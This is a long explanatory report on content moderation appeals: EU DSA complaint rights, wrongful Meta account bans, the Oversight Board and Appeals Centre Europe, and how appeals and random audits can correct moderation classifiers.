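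Germany's national regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about various platforms in 2025, most commonly that they had restricted something without proper reasons. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that the regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several of them about reasons for restrictions and internal complaints.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services to have complaint procedures, including for people whose posts they removed as illegal. It doesn't set a six-month minimum or prohibit fully automated decisions on complaints. The United States has no general federal right to appeal. A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, but an industry group challenged it, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

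Americans who lose an account may have to argue that the platform broke its own terms. Facebook users locked out by hackers have sued Meta for breach of contract. Meta replied that its terms don't contain the guarantee the users rely on, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026).

### Why account bans are harder to contest

When a platform removes a post, both sides know which post is in dispute. After a ban, the user may not know whether the platform acted on a year of strikes, one very serious violation or signs that the account is fake. The Oversight Board found that Meta's public explanations were inconsistent, with one page listing a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another listing it after ten.

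The ban also cuts users off from their evidence. They may no longer be able to open the post in question, their messages or the page that shows their past violations. Some people told the Oversight Board that they opened a new account to ask for help and lost that one too, because Meta prohibits banned users from creating accounts.

An appeal process designed to check posts can work as intended and still reject an appeal from an innocent user whose account was hacked. If an intruder uses the account to post abusive images, a reviewer who looks only at the posts will correctly conclude that the account broke the rules. The evidence that someone else posted them is in login records and identity documents.

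Instagram has few penalties short of a ban. Before disabling an account for repeated violations, it restricts only live broadcasting, which is a weak warning to the many people who never broadcast. The next penalty is losing the account, so a mistake at that stage harms the user much more than a mistake about one post.

Many of the more than 750 public comments on the Board's case came from people whose accounts Meta had disabled, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments are not a random sample, and the Board calls these experiences anecdotal. But the Board rightly argues that running the same information through the same software again is not an effective appeal. It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and it wants people to review borderline cases.

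### People who could not reach a person

In 2025 and 2026, journalists reported many cases of users who lost their Meta accounts and could not get a mistake corrected. In August 2025, the San Francisco television station ABC7 News took up the cases of Charles Fossett-Lee and Diego Urbina, whom Meta had accused of child sexual exploitation and banned. Both had appealed without success. *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reports that after the station asked about them, Meta found that it had removed the accounts in error. The station's follow-up, *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*, reports that Meta would not say how or why this happened.

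The most prominent investigation is The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026). Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal, had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta told her that she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she appealed, and that a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never identified the post at issue.

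Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta closed them for alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after a newspaper asked about them.

The Times raised five accounts with Meta. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), Meta said it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason. It said hackers had broken the rules on the other two, and it restored both. Another user, the influencer Roberto Suarez, got his account back, lost it again a few weeks later over alleged copyright violations, and regained it after the paper made another enquiry.

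Meta replied that its older moderation tools had banned all five accounts. If so, these cases are not evidence against its new AI tools, which it said make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and find 10% more violations. But the reply does not address the appeals, which failed to correct mistakes that Meta found once a newspaper asked.

It is also unclear whether people or software decided the appeals. The users believed software did, but Meta had announced in March that people would keep the leading role in appeals against account suspensions. The Hansons live in the EU, so under Article 20 software alone should not have decided theirs, but outsiders can't check whether it did. A platform could settle the question by stating in each answer whether a person reviewed the account and what they looked at.

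Similar reports continued after the Times article. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her accounts in September 2026 and heard within minutes of appealing that her case was closed. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she thought would get her human support, but reached another chatbot. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) relays these details from The Canadian Press and CBC News. Meta has not publicly explained why it disabled her accounts, so it is unclear whether the ban was a mistake.

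These stories show that some users with a good case could not get it heard through the official process. They can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people with a strong case are more likely to contact a journalist and journalists choose the clearest examples.

### Do appeals make moderation seem fair?

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of the appeal designs improved participants' ratings of how fair, accurate or trustworthy the decision was, or of how much control they felt.

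In their written appeals, participants contested the decision and also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. Reviewing one post can't address those broader objections.

Atreja and colleagues point out an important limitation of this result. The cases were hypothetical, and nothing a participant wrote could change the outcome, which was always unfavourable. So the experiment shows that the chance to make an argument didn't console people who were going to lose anyway. On a real platform some appeals succeed, and people who win may well view the process more favourably.

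*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports on nine workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. The participants proposed ways to contest decisions and wanted better communication, people like themselves involved in decisions, and a more compassionate process. The paper also describes how Facebook suspended Native Americans because its software mistook their surnames for false ones. Many appealed individually, but Facebook didn't change the software until they went to the press.

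*Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) cites evidence that explaining a removal can make the affected user see it as fairer and want to stay in the community. YouTube creators associate fairness with having a say in the decision, according to work cited in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024).

These studies measure what people think of a decision, not whether it was right. A platform could please nearly everyone who appeals by restoring every post, including those that harm other people. The evidence suggests that an appeal button does little to make decisions seem fair if users get no explanation and see no chance of winning.

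### Keeping appeals open without drowning in them

Spammers can appeal too, with almost no effort. Suppose a platform correctly closes 1,000,000 spam accounts and wrongly closes 20,000 real ones. If spammers appeal for 20% of their accounts and real users for 60% of theirs, reviewers get 212,000 appeals, of which only 12,000, or about one in 18, should succeed.

If the platform requires a form that 90% of the appealing spammers and 20% of the real users abandon, the queue shrinks to 29,600 appeals, about a third of which deserve to succeed. Reviewers can give each one more attention, but 2,400 real users lose their only chance to have the decision reversed.

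Atreja and colleagues tested an appeal form on r/pics from April to August 2022. They randomly assigned 880 banned users to either the ordinary process or the form, which asked about their behaviour and the community's rules and took about five minutes. Moderators saw an appeal in the second group only after the user had completed the form. The moderators then talked to the user and decided as usual.

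| | Ordinary process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals moderators replied to | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the queue by 70%, and moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% without it. The number of appeals granted did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a serious drop. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, and the ordinary rate was only 11%.

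The researchers also estimated each appeal's chance of success from the user's first message. People with stronger cases were more likely to finish the form. The published regression implies that someone with almost no chance of success would finish it about 26% of the time, and someone with an even chance about 66%, so about a third of people with an even chance would still have given up. Because success means persuading the moderators, the study doesn't show how many of the people who gave up had been wrongly banned.

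The experiment ended before ChatGPT existed. An LLM can now fill in such a form in seconds, so the form deters spammers less than it did in 2022. It is still a burden for real users who write slowly or know the language poorly. Proof of identity is harder to automate, but requiring it excludes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to stop handling complaints for a reasonable time from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the largest platforms' reports that they did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of these suspensions, roughly one for every five complaints it handled. The suspensions may have stopped a great deal of spam, but a platform that misjudges which complaints are unfounded blocks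 further complaints from people it has already treated unfairly. An independent check of a random sample would show how often platforms make this mistake.

The number of appeals doesn't by itself make human review impossible. Instagram's 11.9 million complaints about closed accounts in the EU come to about 66,000 a day. At two minutes each, they would take 2,200 hours of work a day, or about 275 people on eight-hour shifts. Meta says that around 40,000 people work on safety and security. But two minutes is too short to investigate a hacked account, and at 20 minutes each, the appeals would need about 2,700 people a day. A platform could save the longer reviews for established accounts with years of ordinary activity, and briefly check accounts that were a day old when it closed them.

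## What can an appeal body outside the platform correct?

A user who loses an appeal inside the company can sometimes take the dispute to an outside body. Users of Meta's platforms have two main options. The Oversight Board takes a few dozen cases a year, and Meta has committed to following its rulings on them. In the EU, out-of-court dispute settlement bodies take any dispute within their scope, but platforms don't have to follow their decisions.

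### The Oversight Board

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members judge whether a decision on a post followed Meta's rules, values and human rights commitments. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has committed if it dislikes a ruling, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, Reuters reported. Despite the trust, Meta could decline to fund the Board after 2028.

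Very few appeals to Facebook's Oversight Board become cases. Users sent about 524,000 requests between October 2020 and June 2021, and the Board decided 11 cases in the first half of 2021, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Facebook oversight board cross check moderation transparency report* (2021). About 46% of the requests came from the United States and Canada. The Board suspected that users in Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Facebook, even though they appealed less.

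Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* counts 53 case decisions and one policy advisory opinion in 2024. Of the case decisions, 32 were standard decisions, which are in-depth reviews, and two were expedited decisions for emergencies. The other 19 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its decision on a post after the Board selects the case. Meta therefore corrected itself after outside attention in at least 19 cases, much as it did when newspapers asked about banned accounts.

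With annual spending of $30 million, the Oversight Board's 54 decisions in a year cost more than $550,000 each. That is far too much to spend on correcting one post, so the Board's value depends mostly on what its rulings change for other users. It therefore prefers cases that could affect many people or raise important questions about Meta's policies. It also makes wider recommendations, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may reject.

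### Dispute settlement under Article 21

Article 21 of the DSA lets people in the EU take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. They can contest removals, account suspensions, lost payments and decisions to leave a reported post up. The bodies' decisions are advisory, as the researcher Paddy Leerssen explains in an interview with Tech Policy Press (2025). Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The bodies normally have up to 90 days to decide.

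Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, so its first money came indirectly from Meta. Its staff check whether a decision followed the platform's own rules. They don't consider whether a post is illegal, and they don't take disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. These exclusions are serious because many people who say Meta wrongly banned them had lost control of their accounts to hackers or been falsely accused of child exploitation.

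| | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Meta, through a trust | A start-up grant and fees from platforms |
| What users can contest | Decisions on individual posts | Decisions on posts, groups and accounts on six platforms |
| Cost to users | Free | Free |
| Time to a decision | Often months for a full review | 65 days on average |
| Decisions | 54 in 2024 | About 10,300 from April 2025 to March 2026 |
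| Must the platform comply? | Yes on the case, no on recommendations | No, but it must engage in good faith |

### What reviewers found when they saw the content

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Facebook accounted for 5,194 of the eligible disputes, Instagram for 4,955, TikTok for 1,738 and YouTube for 488.

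By the end of March the Centre had made 10,285 decisions. Its staff saw the content in 2,907 of them and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those (59%). The other 7,378 were default decisions, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the content.

Only the 59% overturn rate is evidence about the platforms' judgment. Counting defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but nobody at the Centre examined the content in those cases. News coverage can easily combine the two, as when Tech Policy Press reported that the Centre had overturned more than three-quarters of platform decisions in its first 1,500 rulings, a figure that included defaults.

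| Dispute about | Eligible | Decided after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

For removed posts, the rate was 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. The rates differed more for posts the platforms had left up: 71% for Instagram, 63% for TikTok, 55% for Facebook and 53% for YouTube. The results also varied widely by rule.

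| Rule | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 58% of 33 | 80% of 45 |
| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |
| Misinformation | 0% of 12 | 31% of 310 |
| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |

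In disputes about restricted goods, the Centre overturned most of the removals and none of the decisions to leave a post up, which suggests that platforms enforce the rule on such goods too strictly, at least in the cases people contest. For hate speech, it found many mistakes both in removals and in decisions to leave posts up.

The 70% figure for hate speech is probably higher than the share of all hate speech reports that platforms mishandle. Three organizations that work on hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up. They know the rules and choose which posts to contest, so their cases should succeed more often than an average report. The Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 58% of YouTube's, and the organizations' choices may also explain some of that gap. People also disagree about what counts as hateful,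 so some of the overturned decisions may have been defensible.

The sample is better evidence of what platforms miss. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes. Most of its cases were about posts in Slovak that had got past the platforms' filters or that the platforms had never assessed.

### When the platform sends nothing

After accepting a dispute, the Centre gives the platform 30 days to send the content. If the platform doesn't respond and the post is still online, reviewers can judge it from the user's link. They can't do this for a removed post or a closed account, so those disputes usually end in a default decision. Platforms sent the content in only about a third of decided cases about removed posts.

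Disputes about account suspensions were far less likely to lead to a decision based on the content. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspensions between June 2025 and March 2026, and just over 5,000 were within the Centre's scope. Fewer than 150 led to such a decision, or about one in 100 of all requests. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

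Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has provided the details that the platforms agreed would be enough. Sometimes they send only the short biography from the user's profile. Some argue that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, and YouTube maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments at all. The argument about bans is weak, because Article 21 applies to the same decisions as the internal complaint system, and these include account closures.

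In some cases, platforms may have a better reason for not sending the post the Centre asks for, the last one that supposedly broke the rules. They had closed most of the eligible accounts under their account policies, which cover things like fake identities. If a platform closed an account because of how its owner logged in, no post would settle the dispute, and the platform would have to share other evidence. Platforms, regulators and the dispute bodies are now discussing common standards for the evidence platforms should send.

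A default decision rarely gives users what they wanted. Unlike a default judgment in an ordinary court, which the winner can usually enforce, it is only advice to a company that has already failed to answer. The Centre says it hears every week from frustrated people in this position.

Platforms may not act even after a full review. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three hate speech groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In March 2026 it reviewed 20 racist comments about Black footballers on Instagram and told Meta to remove them all, but several stayed up. Platforms have acted for other users. Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude picture, which had the nipples blurred as Meta's rules require, about three months after the photographer went to the Centre.

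The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that the Article 21 bodies together reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed cases. It doesn't report how many of those were defaults. In the same six months, Instagram alone received about 13.4 million internal complaints about closed accounts and removed posts. Platforms' own complaint systems have reversed nearly 50 million decisions since the law took effect, so they directly correct far more mistakes than the outside bodies do.

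Users would probably take more disputes to outside bodies if more of them knew they could. Platforms must tell users about these bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe says the platforms have made no progress on doing so clearly. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but it didn't answer a follow-up letter in December.

### The Board's first ruling on a permanent ban

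Under its rules, the Oversight Board can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, but it can consider a ban if Meta refers one. In June 2026 it decided its first such case, about the Instagram account that had threatened a journalist. The account had more than 70,000 followers. The five posts Meta referred included the two with a bullseye over her face and a third that made sexual accusations against her without evidence.

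When the journalist first complained to employees she knew, Meta removed only the sexual accusation. After her second complaint, it found the threats and disabled the account. By then it had suspended the account from live broadcasting ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the account was close to the number of strikes that triggers an automatic ban.

The Oversight Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It considered the threats credible and noted that repeated penalties hadn't changed the user's behaviour. But it criticized Meta for leaving the journalist at risk, and said earlier action would also have given the user more chances to change.

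Meta can permanently ban an account for accumulated strikes or for a single very serious violation. The Board also found Meta's explanations of these two routes hard to follow. For a single serious violation, reviewers weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board thought were so broad that two reviewers could reach different results from the same facts. It also suggested milder penalties than a ban, such as making an account read-only for a set period.

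Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations and instead published principles for the whole industry. Under these principles, companies should publish the thresholds for bans, let banned users see their record and appeal options, and report how many accounts they close under each route. They should also share information about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence. Meta did not have to reply to the principles within 60 days, because that deadline applies only to recommendations.

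The Oversight Board announced a second case about a banned account on 2 December 2026. Its announcement, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules, and Meta disabled the account. The case concerns when a name or picture alone justifies a ban.

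Meta referred this case too, and says the account's owner never appealed. Neither case therefore tests what happens when a user tells Meta that a ban was a mistake, which was the main complaint in the public comments on the first case. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. For now, a wrongly banned user can benefit from those recommendations only indirectly, unless Meta chooses to refer that user's case.

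### How one ruling reaches other posts

A ruling from the Oversight Board binds Meta only in the case it decides, though under the Board's charter Meta should also consider applying it to identical posts in a similar context. Correcting a mistake can affect many posts when the mistake is in a bank of banned images. If a reviewer wrongly adds a picture to the bank, matching software removes every copy, whoever posts it. In 2022, the Board found that this had happened with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Deleting the bank entry stops future removals, whereas winning an appeal may restore only one copy.

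The Board therefore asked Meta to re-examine a banked item when many users successfully appeal its removal. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and a system to detect spikes in removals of innocent content.

Rulings can also change a platform's rules. Meta removed Iranian protest posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters were using it as political rhetoric, and Meta began to allow it in that setting. In 2024 the Board persuaded Meta to stop automatically treating the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise when it appeared near the name of a banned person or group. According to Meta, that word led to more removals than any other.

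Other recommendations change the appeal process for all users. At the Board's request, Meta began letting users add context to their appeals in 2023. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals about removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of the users who appealed added context. The Board says the option now covers all of Meta's content rules. The Board's account seems to conflict with the European Commission's preliminary finding in October 2025 that users did not appear able to explain themselves when they appealed. The Board does not report how often the added context changed the outcome.

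The Article 21 bodies have no comparable way to change a rule. Appeals Centre Europe decides each dispute separately and doesn't comment on general policy. But the groups that bring many disputes can collect the results as evidence of a wider failure. The Centre passed some of their cases to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. The DSA lists compliance with the bodies' decisions as one way large platforms can reduce such risks, so a regulator could put pressure on a platform that keeps ignoring the decisions.

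### Have the Board's recommendations reduced errors?

The Board says Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Many of these concern transparency, though, and implementing one doesn't always mean doing what the Board asked. For example, the Board wanted Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool Meta has closed, access to its replacement within three weeks. The Board would consider this done once Meta supplied a list of the former users and showed how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and launched a new application portal. It then marked the recommendation "Complete" and described its commitment as "Implementing in Part".

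The published measurements of the Board's effect are not error rates either. After Meta allowed the Iranian slogan, posts containing it rose by 29% on the same Instagram pages, groups and accounts. After the change on "shaheed", the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. We would expect both increases if Meta had stopped removing innocent posts. But a new wave of protests or a war would also make people use these words more, and some of the additional posts may break other rules.

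Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that improved notices about removals requested by governments raised notification rates by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. More people learned why a post had disappeared, which helps them appeal, but this doesn't show that Meta made fewer mistakes. In an earlier report, Turner links the Board's work to Meta's efforts to reduce wrongful removals but doesn't isolate the Board's effect. According to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, the Board admits to moments when "hoped-for impact did not materialise".

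Meta could measure the effect directly the next time it accepts a recommendation about a rule. It would take random samples of affected posts from before and after the change, including both removed posts and those left up, and ask reviewers who don't know the dates to judge them all by the new rule. Introducing the change in some countries a few months before others would help separate its effect from the effect of events in the news.

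## How do reviews, appeals and user reports retrain the classifier?

A successful appeal restores one post, but the classifier that removed it will give the next similar post the same score. To avoid repeating the mistake, the platform has to restore and protect identical copies, move a threshold, change the training data or rewrite the rule. Platforms have documented some of these responses, while outsiders can only infer others.

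### From one decision to a changed system

The simplest form of feedback is restoring copies. When Meta has wrongly removed many posts of the same content, one person's appeal is enough to restore them all, according to Meta's *Restored content*. But appeals don't always get a picture out of the matching bank. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 people appealed the removal of a cartoon about police violence and 210 won. Their successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before a picture enters this bank, but that rule had not prevented the original error.

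Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker". After a small number of successful appeals, it stops removals of the matching pictures until reviewers check them again. Reviewers can then move a picture that breaks no rules to an "ignore" bank so that later copies aren't removed. In 2023 only some of the teams that run the banks had this tool. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing they would be confusing without context, so outsiders can't tell how well the corrections work.

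A platform could also respond to a run of successful appeals by raising the threshold for removal. Meta announced higher thresholds in January 2025, but it announced them as a policy change. No platform discussed here has published a rule that ties thresholds to appeal results, so this use of appeals is an inference.

The use of human decisions as training labels is better documented. Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' verdicts. Roblox (2025), a games platform with many young users, says it adds an example to its dataset when a user wins an appeal. It also collects examples from abuse reports, cases that were hard for the model to classify and people who try to get past the system. Roblox told Fox News that it measures false positives from the software that shuts down game servers where players break the rules, and trains the software on them.

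Human decisions can also show that the rule itself needs work. Roblox sends the same examples to several people, and if they agree on fewer than 80%, it revises the policy or the training. This test is weak when violations are rare, because chance alone can produce agreement above 80%. Because retraining a model takes time, Roblox was also exploring rules that AI would write automatically from user reports.

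Researchers at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu have built a system that people can correct without retraining it (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Case as Judge*). The system finds the 16 past cases most similar to a new post and applies the most common label among those that are similar enough. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person. Moderators can therefore fix a mistake by relabelling a past case, adding a new case or making an old case harder to match.

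### A phrase the classifier never learns

All of these corrections depend on somebody noticing the mistake. The platform learns the right answer only for posts that someone reviewed, and its own decisions largely determine which posts those are. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes this selective labels problem in lending, where lenders find out whether people repay only if they grant the loan.

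Suppose outsiders mistake a friendly greeting in a regional dialect for an insult. The training data contains 500 posts with the phrase, and annotators who didn't know the dialect labelled 450 of them as violations. For simplicity, assume the classifier's score for the phrase is the share of these posts labelled as violations, or 0.9. The platform removes posts without review if they score above 0.8.

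Each month 10,000 people innocently post the greeting, but only 20 appeal. Reviewers restore 16 of these posts and wrongly reject the other four appeals. The effect on the score depends on which posts the platform adds to its training data and how it labels them.

| Labels added in a month | Violation | Harmless | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every removal, as a violation unless reversed | 9,984 | 16 | 0.99 |
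| Appealed posts only | 4 | 16 | 0.87 |
| A random 1% of removals | 20 | 80 | 0.78 |
| The same 1%, each counted 100 times | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.23 |

If the platform counts removals that nobody appeals as correct, the classifier keeps rating the harmless greeting as an almost certain violation, and retraining never corrects the error. If the platform retrains only on appealed posts, the greeting's score drops below 0.8 after five months and 50,000 wrongful removals. This assumes that people keep posting the greeting and appealing its removal. If they give up, the classifier gets no new labels and the automatic removals continue.

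The random sample gets the score below 0.8 in a month because it supplies 100 new labels instead of 20, with the same share of mistaken labels. A platform's missing labels are partly its own choice, because it usually still has the removed post and can pay someone to read it. A lender, by contrast, can't find out whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

### What appeals, reports and queues leave out

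Appeals by authors reveal wrongful removals but provide almost no information about missed violations. They also come from people who are persistent and think they can win. Suppose 1,000 removed posts look identical to the classifier and half of them were wrongly removed. If authors appeal 10% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the rest, the platform gets 60 appeals, 50 of them against wrongful removals. A classifier trained on these appeals would estimate an 83% chance that such a post was wrongly removed, when the true chance is 50%.

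Successful appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives the example of a platform that reverses 47,000 of a million removals without new evidence. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few people appealed. If the platform's target was at most 3%, it missed it unless more than about 36% of the reversals were unjustified. A low number of reversals doesn't show that few removals were wrong, because a platform can lower the number by granting fewer appeals.

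A platform can use a justified reversal as a training label for that post, but it can't get a label from the absence of an appeal. It also has to check why it restored each post. Agarwal and colleagues warn that records of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after a faulty classifier removed them. Meta also restores posts whose links were once malicious but have since become safe. If it labelled these posts as having always been harmless, it would train the classifier to ignore malicious links.

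User reports mostly reveal missed violations, and only where somebody saw the post and objected. A threat in a private group whose members all approve of it may never be reported. Confirmed reports still set an upper limit on recall. If a platform removed a million posts, and reports led it to find another 140,000 it had wrongly left up, its recall at the first decision was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. This holds only if the million includes every rule-breaking post the platform removed by means other than user reports.

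Reports can also be malicious. If 300 opponents of an activist report each of her posts, and the platform treats every report as a violation, they can train the classifier to remove similar posts by other people. A platform should wait for a reviewer's verdict before using a report as a label. Stack Overflow's *The unfriendly robot* (2020) describes how the programmers' forum recorded whether moderators accepted or declined each flag on a comment. Declined flags are useful too, because they provide examples of harmless comments that annoyed somebody.

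Reviewers label only the posts that reach them. If the queue is strictly ranked and nobody ever reads the lowest fifth, those posts get no labels. The classifier therefore learns a lot about viral and borderline posts but very little about the ones it leaves up with high confidence, including violations in slang it doesn't recognize.

### Random samples and reweighting

A random audit avoids these biases because every post has a known chance of review. In January 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta to check a representative sample of its automated removals continuously, reverse the mistakes and learn from them. The Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) says that Meta never addressed this recommendation, but merged it with another about detecting text in images. The cases in that decision show the need for such checks, because Meta had wrongly removed 15 posts about breast cancer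 in late 2024 and restored them only after the Board asked about them.

If the auditors misjudge the dialect greeting in the same way as the original annotators, the audit won't catch the error. A platform can also sample more heavily from some groups of posts, such as automatic removals in a language with few appeals, as long as it records each post's chance of being selected.

It needs those chances for reweighting, in which each reviewed post counts as 1 divided by its chance of review. If reviewers see every post with a middling score and a random 1% of automatic removals, a post from the first group counts once and a post from the second counts 100 times. In the last row of the table, the 100 sampled greetings therefore stand for all 10,000, and the score falls to 0.23. But a mislabelled post from the second group also counts 100 times, so weighted results from small samples can vary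 a lot by chance.

Reweighting can't help with posts that had no chance of review, because those posts have no labels to weight. Developers then need strong assumptions to extrapolate from other cases, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions.

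Hidden information causes a separate problem. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the bias remains if unrecorded facts affect both which cases are chosen and what the right answer is. Appeals have this problem because authors usually know what they meant, which affects both whether they appeal and whether they deserve to win. In the example of the 1,000 identical posts, no weight based on the content could correct the 83%, because the innocent posts look the same as the others. A random audit avoids both problems because the platform itself sets the chance of review.

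### Reserving reviews for what the system needs to learn

Random audits use many reviews on posts the classifier already judges well. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes how a platform must choose, for each uncertain post, between automatic removal, which saves labour, and human review, which alone produces feedback. A platform could therefore reserve some reviews for the posts whose labels would improve the classifier most.

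BACID, the admission rule by Lykouris and Weng, assumes that the platform already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. Their learning version, OLBACID, estimates this from the posts that people review. The usual method for such problems is optimism, which means that the system uses the highest plausible value for reviewing a type of post while reviewers have seen few examples of it. The margin in Meta's ranking system is based on the same idea.

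Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can fail. In their simulation, a text post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good per period, and people view it for 10,000 periods. A video is harmful 95% of the time, and people view it for 1,000 periods. At first only text posts arrive. Later, an average of 0.6 text posts and 0.4 videos arrive per period, while the reviewer finishes one item every two periods.

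BACID limits each type's queue to β × (value of a review per period) × lifetime, where β is about 0.007 here. The limit is at least 0.007 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 35 for text posts and at most 0.007 × 1 × 1,000 = 7 for videos, since 1 is the highest value the model allows. Text posts arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, so their queue stays full. Both types take equally long to review, so the reviewer always takes a post from the longer queue.

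The reviewer therefore saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived. Without labels, the system kept estimating their average harm at zero and left them all up, losing an average of 0.95 units per video per period. Removing them all would have lost only 0.05. Optimism counts what a review would save on the post itself but leaves out the value of the first few labels for decisions about every later video.

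OLBACID adds a second way for posts to reach the reviewer:

1. For each type, the system calculates a range of plausible values for the average harm. In the simulation this is the average so far plus or minus √(8 ln t / n), where t is the current period and n the number of posts of that type reviewed.
2. If the range extends clearly to both sides of zero, the system can't tell whether to leave such posts up or remove them. It then puts the new post in a separate labelling queue, which holds one post at a time.
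3. The reviewer always takes the post in the labelling queue first. When that queue is empty, the reviewer works through the ordinary one.

Around period 5,500, if videos had an average harm of 0.9, the range for videos would lie entirely above zero after about 85 reviews, and the system would then remove videos by default. The upper limit on how many posts enter the labelling queue grows only with the logarithm of time, so labelling takes a shrinking share of the reviewer's work. Lykouris and Weng prove that OLBACID's average regret has the same main term as BACID's, plus terms that shrink as the system runs longer.

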